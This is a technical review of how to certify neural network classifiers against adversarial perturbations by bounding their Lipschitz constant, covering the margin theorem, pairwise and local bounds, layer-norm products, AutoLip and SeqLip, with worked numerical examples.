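# Certifying neural network robustness by bounding the Lipschitz constant

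## Networks, Lipschitz constants and what a robustness certificate must prove

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In a neural network classifier, it limits how much the class scores can change when the input changes slightly. If that limit is low enough, the predicted class cannot change, and a proof of this is a robustness certificate. In 1864, Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a form of the condition that defines L, in work on Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to have a known constant.

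Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the alterations as small but "intentionally worst-case". Random noise of the same size rarely does any harm, so a network can pass every test with random noise and still fail against someone who searches for the right change. Szegedy and colleagues also bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a perturbation and multiplied these bounds together. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit them with the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

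### A ReLU network and a small example

A feed-forward network passes its input, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every layer but the last then applies an activation function to each entry, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. One entry together with its ReLU is a neuron, and the number that enters the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. The last layer produces the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, or minus the logit of a specified competing class.

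A ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. The activation pattern at a given input is the list of which neurons are on. Among inputs that share a pattern, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

The following network is small enough to draw on the back of an envelope, and it will serve to compare the different bounds by number:

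f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

It has one real input and three hidden neurons, and it predicts the positive class when f(x) exceeds 0.5. (In the language of logits, the positive class has the logit f(x), the negative class has the constant logit 0.5, and the margin of the positive class is f(x) − 0.5.) Three neurons could in principle form eight patterns, but only four occur:

| Input | Neurons that are on | f(x) | Slope |
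|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | first | x | 1 |
| 1 < x < 2 | first and second | 1 | 0 |
| x > 2 | all three | x − 1 | 1 |

From left to right, the graph is flat at height 0, rises to height 1, stays flat there, and then rises indefinitely.

At the input x = 1.5, in the middle of the plateau, the score is 1, so the prediction is positive. Moving right never lowers the score. Moving left leaves it at 1 until x = 1, after which it falls, reaching the threshold at x = 0.5, where the prediction flips. The prediction changes nowhere else on the line, so the distance from x = 1.5 to the decision boundary is exactly 1. No correct method can certify a larger radius at this input, and a weak one will certify much less.

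### Measuring a perturbation

The literature mostly uses three norms to measure whether a perturbation is small. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's entries, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any entry. A certified radius means little without its norm, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes in each. Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1, while brightening one pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in all three. For an input with two entries, the perturbations up to a given size fill a diamond in l1, a circle in l2 and a square in l-infinity, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness.

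Each norm on inputs has a dual norm. The dual norm of a weight vector w is the largest value of w·v over all perturbations v of size at most 1, which is the most that such a perturbation can raise a linear score with weights w. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, a perturbation of l-infinity size 1 can raise both entries by 1 and so raise the score by 7, the l1 norm of the weights. A perturbation of l2 size 1 raises the score most when it points along the weight vector, and the gain is 5, the l2 norm of the weights. A perturbation of l1 size 1 raises the score most when it changes only the second entry, and the gain is 4, the largest weight and so the l-infinity norm of the weights. So l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual.

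The operator norm extends this from one score to many. For a matrix A, it is the largest norm of Av over all v with norm at most 1, where v and Av may be measured in different norms. If both norms are Euclidean, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of A. If A has a single row, and hence a single output, the operator norm is the dual norm of that row. The example network has one input and one output, so all these norms reduce to the absolute value.

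### Global and local constants, and the Jacobian

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of f over a region X is the supremum of

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of distinct points x and y in X. If X is the whole input space the constant is global; if X is a smaller region, such as the set of images within a stated distance of one photograph, it is local. A global constant has to cover pairs of inputs that lie far apart and may look like nothing the network will ever receive. That can make it a poor description of what happens near one input, which is why *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) works with small l-infinity balls instead. Both notions apply to the scores and not to the predicted class. The class jumps at the decision boundary, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

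Checking all pairs of points is hopeless, but there is a shortcut through derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and over an open convex region

L(f, X) = sup ‖J(x)‖ over x in X,

where the norm on the right is the operator norm that matches the chosen input and output norms. For a network with one output the right-hand side is the largest dual norm of the gradient. Most of the methods for bounding a Lipschitz constant are attempts to bound this supremum.

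The Lipschitz constant is at most the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm. The change in output from x to y accumulates along the straight line between them, and the Jacobian at each point on that line stretches a step by at most the supremum. The Lipschitz constant is also at least the supremum. At a point where the Jacobian's norm is close to the supremum, a tiny step in the direction it stretches most gives a ratio of output change to input change that can be made arbitrarily close to the supremum.

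The region must be convex so that the straight line stays inside it. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proved the identity for functions with creases and several outputs, and stated it for any open region. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the proof uses convexity without assuming it. The example network shows why the assumption is needed. Let the region consist of two separate intervals, from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The slope is 0 throughout both, but f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Choosing points near 0 and near 1 therefore gives ratios as close to 1 as one wishes, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 rather than 0.

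A ReLU network has no derivative at its creases, but these form a set of measure zero, since by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis handle the creases with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, which at a crease is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points. For a single ReLU at zero, this set is the interval from 0 to 1. The norm of a weighted average of Jacobians is never larger than the largest norm among them, so the creases do not change the supremum. The same argument appears in *LipBaB* (2021). The convention is therefore to take the supremum only over points where the derivative exists.

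Software does not always follow the convention. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so when it applies the chain rule at x = 0, it returns 2.

The example network has slopes 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the identity gives an exact global Lipschitz constant of 1. The local constant is 0 over the open interval from 1 to 2, but becomes 1 if the interval is extended past either end of this plateau.

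### Why only an upper bound will do

We can read the constant off a table for three neurons. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks in general, so in practice we have to use some other number K. Whether K can certify robustness depends on whether it is above or below the true constant.

At x = 1.5, the score of the example network must fall by 0.5 before the prediction flips. If K is at least the Lipschitz constant, a perturbation of size d lowers the score by at most K·d, so no perturbation with K·d below 0.5 can change the prediction. A K that is far too large makes the certified radius needlessly small, but the certificate stays true. A K that is too small can make the certificate false. With K = 0.25, the same calculation would certify every perturbation smaller than 2, although x = 0.4, only 1.1 away, already receives the other prediction. Sampling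 can easily produce such an underestimate, because the largest slope found at a thousand inputs is only a lower bound on the constant, and it is 0 if all thousand inputs lie on the plateau.

Errors in the published Lipschitz constants of common activation functions also show why a certificate must not underestimate the constant. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid among the functions with constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the correct value is 1/4. Bounds computed with the old value are still valid but looser than necessary. If the published value had been too low, no certificate that relied on it would have guaranteed robustness.

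Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

### Robustness, soundness and completeness

A classifier is robust at an input x, for a radius ε and a chosen norm, if it gives the same prediction at every input within distance ε of x. Li and colleagues express this as minimizing the margin between the predicted class and each competing class over all inputs within that distance. If every minimum is positive, the prediction cannot change. An attack searches for an input with a low or negative margin, so it can only establish an upper bound on the minimum. A certificate requires a proven lower bound above zero. A failed attack does not provide one, because a better attack might succeed.

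A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It can be small because the boundary is close or because the method is crude, and the radius alone is not enough to determine which. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. A linear classifier with tiny margins is trivial to certify but not robust, and there may be no practical way to prove that a network is robust even when it is very hard to fool.

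A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog may have a large certified radius around that input. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a fixed radius. If the method is sound, this figure never exceeds the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust at that radius.

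A sound method never certifies an input that is not robust. A complete method also settles every case, so if it withholds a certificate, an adversarial example exists. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for neural network verifiers, in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

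Lipschitz certificates are sound but usually incomplete. Their main rival is linear bound propagation, which follows a whole region of inputs through the network. It needs pre-activation bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each neuron's pre-activation over the region, and interval arithmetic gives rough initial bounds layer by layer. A neuron is stable if its limits have the same sign, because its ReLU is then linear over the region, and unstable if they straddle zero. In the example network, all three neurons are stable for inputs within 0.25 of x = 1.5, but the second and third are unstable for inputs within 0.75. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats CROWN and DeepPoly as the same analysis. Both bound each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and substitute these lines backwards through the layers, until the output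 lies between two linear functions of the input whose extremes over the region are easy to find. The resulting bounds can be loose, so this method is also sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes it complete by splitting the problem into cases, such as one with an unstable neuron on and one with it off, and bounding each case separately. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues report that it took first place in 2026.

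## From a Lipschitz bound and a score margin to a guaranteed radius

Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound on the logits, and correcting for the fact that two logits can move towards each other at the same time, gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

### The margin theorem

Let F(x) be the vector of logits, y the predicted class and M the margin. Suppose that L is a Lipschitz bound for F when the l_p norm measures both the input and the vector of logits. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which makes l_q the dual norm of l_p. Then no perturbation δ with

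‖δ‖_p < M / (2^(1/q) · L)

changes the prediction. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for l1, √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the l2 case, and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) has a proof for every l_p norm.

The proof is short. Suppose that δ lets some other class j catch up with y. Class y led by at least M beforehand, so if its logit changes by a and the logit of j changes by b, then b − a is at least M. Now b − a is the dot product of (a, b) with (−1, 1). By the definition of the dual norm, it is at most the l_q norm of (−1, 1), which is 2^(1/q), times the l_p norm of (a, b). These two changes are only part of the change in the whole vector of logits, which has size at most L‖δ‖_p. Hence

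M ≤ b − a ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖(a, b)‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p,

and a perturbation that changes the prediction must have size at least M / (2^(1/q) · L).

If a classifier has logits 4.1, 2.3 and 0.2 at some input and an l2 Lipschitz bound of L = 10, its margin is 1.8 and its certified radius is 1.8 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.127. Leaving out the √2 would give 0.18, which is not safe, because the smallest logit change that closes the gap lowers the first logit by 0.9 and raises the second by 0.9. That change has a Euclidean length of about 1.27, so a perturbation of size 0.127 may be enough to produce it.

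The two logits may tie at exactly the certified radius, so a certifier should check for a strict inequality. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) do this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They found that an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues accepted any input whose logits were all equal, at every radius. Such an input has a margin of zero, so its certified radius should also be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for classifiers trained on three common image datasets.

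### A separate bound for each pair of logits

The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all the output change that L permits falls on the top logit and its rival. Bounding the difference between each pair of logits directly gives a tighter certificate. If L_yj is a Lipschitz bound for F_y − F_j, class j cannot overtake y until the perturbation reaches size (F_y − F_j) / L_yj. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all competing classes j.

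This form is never worse, because the proof above shows that F_y − F_j changes by at most 2^(1/q) · L times the size of the perturbation. L_yj can therefore always be set to 2^(1/q) · L, and any smaller bound is an improvement.

The improvement can be large. Suppose that the three logits above change at rates 7, 1 and −7 along one input direction and are constant in all orthogonal directions. The Lipschitz constant of the whole vector is √(49 + 1 + 49), or about 9.95, so L = 10 is a valid and nearly exact bound, and the theorem still gives 0.127. The first logit's lead over the second changes at rate 6 and its lead over the third at rate 14. Dividing each lead by its rate gives 1.8/6 = 0.3 and 3.9/14 ≈ 0.279, so the certified radius more than doubles, to 0.279. The third class sets the radius, even though the second class is the runner-up. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal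 Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the pairwise certificate is exact for linear classifiers. The logits in this example are linear, so the prediction flips at 0.279.

In a deep network, the pairwise bounds take almost no extra computation because the last layer is linear. If L_body bounds the l2 Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, and w_i is the row of the last weight matrix that produces logit i, then L_body · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is a valid L_yj. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

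The example network has logits f(x) and the constant 0.5, and the Lipschitz constant of the pair is 1. At x = 1.5, the theorem gives a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The pairwise form gives 0.5, because it drops the factor √2, which is needed only when both logits can change. The true distance to the boundary is 1, twice the pairwise radius.

### Bounds that hold only near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is the wrong quantity to use. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine its global constant, however flat the function is around the input in question. They therefore bound each difference of logits only over a ball of radius r around x. If L_yj(r) is such a bound, the certified radius is

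min( r, (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj(r) ),

again taking the smallest value over all j. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, it is enough for the bound to hold on the part of the ball that satisfies this.

The certified radius is capped at r because a local bound gives no information about points outside its ball. In the example network, a ball of radius 0.25 around x = 1.5 lies on the plateau, so the local constant is 0 and the quotient is infinite, but the certified radius is only 0.25. Increasing r can lower the quotient but never raise it, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the r that maximizes the smaller of the two. At x = 1.5 the local constant is 0 up to r = 0.5 and 1 beyond that, so the best certified radius is 0.5, no better than the global constant gave.

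A single step in their proof makes the certified radius half the true one. The change in a logit is the integral of its slope along the path from x to x + δ. Going left from 1.5, the slope is 0 for the first half unit and 1 for the next, so the integral reaches the required 0.5 at the true boundary. The certificate replaces the slope everywhere on the path with its maximum over the ball, so it treats the first half unit as if the slope there were also 1.

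For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained local Lipschitz bounds up to 8 times smaller than global bounds computed in the manner of Szegedy and colleagues, but the two sets of bounds differ in method as well as region. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated these two effects for an image classifier with ordinary training. They estimated that their computed bound was 39.9 times the global constant, and that moving from the global to the local constant would gain only a further factor of 1.13. A factor of 1.82 then remained between the resulting radius and the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack could find. By these estimates, nearly all the slack came from the method of computing the bound, and very little from using a global constant. The estimates are rough because they use the largest gradients found in place of the true constants, so 39.9 is probably too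 high and 1.13 may be too low.

### Why neither number means anything alone

Multiplying every logit in the three-class example by 10 raises the bound to 100 and the margin to 18, so the certified radius is still 0.127. No prediction changes either, but the reported confidence does. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the top class 84% before the rescaling and almost exactly 100% after it.

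A Lipschitz constant of 1000 is therefore no worse in itself than a constant of 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes digit classifiers trained with a constant of 1000 and a target margin of 100 or 300, which is equivalent to a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.1 or 0.3.

A large margin is also uninformative without a bound. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the theorem corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The certified radius depends on the ratio of margin to bound, which training can raise but rescaling cannot.

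### The cost of changing norms

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, usually a poor one. For a perturbation v with n entries,

‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖_∞,

and the right-hand side is attained when every entry changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so n = 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. A common l-infinity target is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255 in every entry. To guarantee it from an l2 certificate takes an l2 radius of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The radius of 0.24 in the last example guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0043, about one brightness step.

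Converting an l-infinity certificate to l2 also gives a weak guarantee. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers every l2 perturbation up to size 8/255, or about 0.031, but it guarantees no larger l2 radius, because an l2 perturbation can change a single entry by its full length. Computing the Lipschitz bound in the norm of the intended guarantee is usually better.

### Counting certified inputs

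The theorem doesn't use the true label, which matters only for certified robust accuracy. In the three-class example, the input counts toward that accuracy at a radius of 0.1 but not 0.15 if the first class is correct, and at no radius if the second class is correct.

Brau and colleagues combine the two conditions by measuring the margin from the true class. In the l2 norm, an input meets both conditions at radius ε if the logit of its true class exceeds every other logit by more than √2 · L · ε. A misclassified input has a negative margin, so it fails. Nobody can run this test once a network is in use, because the true label is unknown.

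### Certifying a whole segmented image

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so one image has about a million margins. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the margin theorem to each pixel, with a bound L on the change in all the pixels' logits together. Simply counting the correctly labelled pixels with a certified radius above ε would ignore that a single perturbation has to flip all the other correctly labelled pixels at once.

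Flipping a pixel with certified radius r changes its logits by at least L·r. Different pixels have separate entries in the output, so the squares of their changes add up in the l2 norm. An attacker with budget ε can therefore flip a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii sum to at most ε². If every pixel has radius 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the simple count certifies nothing, but the attacker can flip at most four pixels in the entire image. Massena and colleagues find the worst case by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would bring the total above ε². Pixels that are already wrong have radius zero and count as lost.

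On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the Lipschitz certificate gave a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at an l2 radius of 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per 1024 by 1024 pixel image. A form of randomized smoothing, applied to an unconstrained network, reached 83.13% but took 62 seconds per image. Smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. At a radius of 0.17 the gap was wider, with 77.34% for the Lipschitz certificate and 84.84% for smoothing.

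These radii are tiny for images of this size. An l2 perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over 3.1 million entries changes each by about one seventieth of a brightness step. The average over pixels also hides results on classes that cover few pixels. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true pixels as a share of all pixels in either set. The overlap was 47.37% on clean images, but they could guarantee only 3.83% at radius 0.1. The true worst-case overlap at that radius may be higher, because the calculation allows any change in the logits up to size L·ε, including changes that no real input produces.

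### Rejecting adversarial inputs

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the same inequality to reject attacks. Suppose that a perturbation δ moves a clean input x to an input x′ with a different predicted class. The old class led by at least M(x), and now the new class leads by at least M(x′), so the difference between their logits has changed by at least the sum of the two margins:

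M(x) + M(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

Since M(x) is not negative, every successful attack of size at most ε ends at a point with margin at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that rejects all inputs with margins this small catches all of these attacks, but it also rejects clean inputs near a decision boundary.

On SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1, this detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10 images. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report that rejecting every input whose certified radius is below ε rejects many more clean images, 59.0% at ε = 0.3. But the margin is below √2 · L · ε exactly when the certified radius is below ε, so the gap must come from some other difference, such as the constants used in the two tests.

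Ordinary pretrained classifiers have no useful global bound, so Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate from the change in margin between two points near the input. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, one detector using this estimate caught 99.7% of attacks at ε = 0.1 and rejected 9.4% of clean images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the l-infinity version caught every attack at ε = 2/255 but rejected 90.5% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this high rejection rate to the factor √n between the norms.

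The paper describes 63.8% of the ResNet-50 attacks as both rejected and formally certified. In each of these cases, the estimate of L was large enough for the inequality to hold. Checking this requires the clean original, which a defender never sees, so the check cannot certify a decision about a live input. The figure fell to 11.6% when the attacker knew about the detector and pushed for a large margin in the wrong class, and an estimate of L that used more computation raised it to 92.6%. With a true upper bound, it would be 100% against any attack within the budget.

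## Multiplying layer norms, and why the product is loose

Every certificate in the last section requires a Lipschitz bound. The oldest way to get one is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the bounds. This is fast enough for very large networks, but for deep networks the product can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude.

### The product bound

If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g, then

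‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖,

so L_g · L_f is a Lipschitz bound for the composition of the two. A feed-forward network is one long composition, and the product of its layers' constants is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole.

For a layer Wx + b the bias cancels, because (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y), and the layer's constant is the operator norm of W. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1 and it adds nothing to the product. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, this gives the product bound

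L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Different layers may use different norms, as long as the norm on one layer's output is also the norm on the next layer's input. In the Euclidean norm, the factors are spectral norms, which are quick to compute, though convolutional layers take some extra work. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product of these norms arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. Training can also keep the product below a limit chosen in advance. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), a projection after each weight update scales down any matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen cap, so the product of the caps bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

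In the example network, the first weight matrix is the column (1, 1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1, 1). Each has spectral norm √3, so the product bound is 3, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Measuring the hidden layer in the l1 or l-infinity norm also gives 3, as 3 × 1 and 1 × 3 respectively. Using 3 instead of 1 reduces the pairwise certified radius at x = 1.5 from 0.5 to about 0.167, one sixth of the true distance to the boundary.

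### Sums and general computation graphs

Many networks also contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, computing x + g(x). By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual block has constant at most 1 + L_g, where L_g is the constant of g. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) derives this bound and multiplies over the blocks. The bound can be loose in the same way as the product. If g(x) = −x/2, it gives 1.5, although x + g(x) = x/2 has constant 0.5.

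Even a block with L_g = 1 doubles the bound, so fifty of them give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced the sum x + g(x) in a network of N blocks with the weighted average (N−1)/N · x + 1/N · g(x), whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if g's is. This kept the bound low only while they also kept the weights small. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. When they relaxed the weights enough to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation they saw in this last model over 393,000 tokens was 160, so it was probably far from the worst case.

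AutoLip, an algorithm by Scaman and Virmaux, extends the two rules to any computation that software can differentiate automatically. Such a computation is a list of simple operations, each of which takes some earlier results as its inputs. AutoLip assigns the network's input the value L₀ = 1 and then goes through the list in order. For the k-th result it computes

L_k = Σ_i (largest possible norm of the derivative of result k with respect to result i) · L_i,

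where i runs over the earlier results that the operation uses. The last value is a Lipschitz bound for the whole computation. On a plain chain of layers it is the product bound.

Scaman and Virmaux work through bounding the Lipschitz constant of the function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, where ω is a positive constant. The term x/2 has Lipschitz constant 1/2 and ω sin x has ω, so the bound for their difference is 1/2 + ω, and taking the absolute value leaves this unchanged. The logarithm has slope at most 1 in x/2, so its bound is 1/2. The total, 1 + ω, is the function's exact Lipschitz constant because at large x where cos x = −1, all the terms come arbitrarily close to their steepest at the same input. In a neural network, the steepest points seldom coincide.

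The product of two varying quantities has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. AutoLip avoids this problem for Wx by treating W as fixed. In a transformer's attention layers, both factors depend on the input, and Luo and colleagues note that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues had to rescale attention and limit the size of the activations before they could bound attention's Lipschitz constant.

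Luo and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with arbitrary skip connections, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and sums over the paths. AutoLip's recursion already covers these graphs and expands into the same sum, although they present the bound as new and describe the 2018 work as restricted to sequential networks. They also say that cutting a graph at the points every path must pass through, then multiplying the bounds of the pieces, gives a much tighter bound than summing over paths. But if each piece's bound is itself a sum over paths, the product expands to the original sum, so cutting the graph saves computation without tightening the bound.

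### Why the layers' worst cases do not combine

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a ReLU network at an input x is

J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. The layer stretches the first column of V the most, and what comes out points along the first column of U. The product bound equals the true constant only if, at some input, the direction that comes out of each layer is also the one that the next layer stretches most.

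The product bound can be loose even with two layers. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Together the layers multiply each coordinate by 10, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10.

The ReLUs between the layers can do little to change this. Each ReLU acts as a gate that passes or deletes one coordinate, and a set of such gates cannot rotate one direction into another. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of the first layer's strongest output, and v the unit vector that the second layer stretches most. With gates s_i between 0 and 1, the component of the gated u along v has size |Σ s_i u_i v_i|. This is largest when the gates keep the coordinates where u_i v_i is positive and switch off the rest, or the reverse if the negative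 products have the larger total magnitude. The maximum is 1 only if u and v are equal or opposite.

In the example network, u is (1, 1, 1)/√3 and v is (1, −1, 1)/√3, so the three products are 1/3, −1/3 and 1/3. Switching off the second neuron leaves a sum of 2/3, which lowers the bound from 3 to 2. The rest of the gap comes from the biases, which prevent any input from turning on the first and third neurons without the second.

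No method that ignores the biases could give a valid bound below 2. With the same weights but biases of 0, −2 and −1 instead of 0, −1 and −2, the slope between 1 and 2 would be 2. If the ReLUs were also replaced by absolute values, which have Lipschitz constant 1 too, that slope would be 3. The product bound has to cover that network as well, because it uses nothing about the activations except their Lipschitz constant. Syed and Hu identify this as its main weakness, since the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1, while the absolute value's slope can be −1. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) construct networks with d hidden neurons and a product bound of d, in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to d/2.

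### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux turned the argument about directions into a second algorithm, SeqLip, for networks without skip connections. It begins by letting every gate take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. The largest norm of W_K D_{K−1} … D₁ W₁ over all such gates is still a valid Lipschitz bound. Because the norm is convex in each gate, only the values 0 and 1 need checking. However, a network with nine hidden layers of 20 neurons each still has 2¹⁸⁰ combinations.

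SeqLip therefore splits the problem at the weight matrices. It decomposes each one as UΣVᵀ and divides Σ between the two neighbouring activation layers, with a square root of it going to each. (The first and last matrices have only one such neighbour, which gets all of Σ.) The bound is then

∏_k max over s_k of ‖S_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(s_k) U_k S_k‖,

where k runs over the activation layers, s_k is the list of gates in layer k, and S_k is Σ_k or its square root. Each factor involves only one layer's gates, so the 2¹⁸⁰ combinations become nine separate searches over 2²⁰, about a million each. The split costs some tightness, because each factor can choose its own worst direction without regard to the others. The example network has one hidden layer and so needs no split. SeqLip gives it the bound 2 found above, and a certified radius of 0.25 at x = 1.5.

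How much SeqLip can lower the bound depends on how far the largest singular value of each matrix exceeds the second. If all the singular values are equal, the matrix stretches every direction equally, so misalignment cannot lower the bound. If the largest dominates, each activation layer multiplies the bound by the overlap |Σ s_i u_i v_i|, taken with the gates that maximize it. Scaman and Virmaux proved that for independent random directions this overlap tends to 1/π as the layer gets wider. The absolute values of the products u_i v_i add up to about 2/π, and the positive products contribute half of this. Without gates, the positive and negative products would nearly cancel, so the ReLUs can restore some of the alignment, but less than a third of it. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the bound would shrink by a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

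Trained networks gain much less. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer, small enough for a grid search over the input plane to come close to the true constant:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest slope in grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

In the 10-layer network, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of 7.8. If the nine activation layers had random directions and dominant singular values, the factor would have been π⁹, or nearly 30,000. The SeqLip bound is still 144 times the largest slope found in the grid search.

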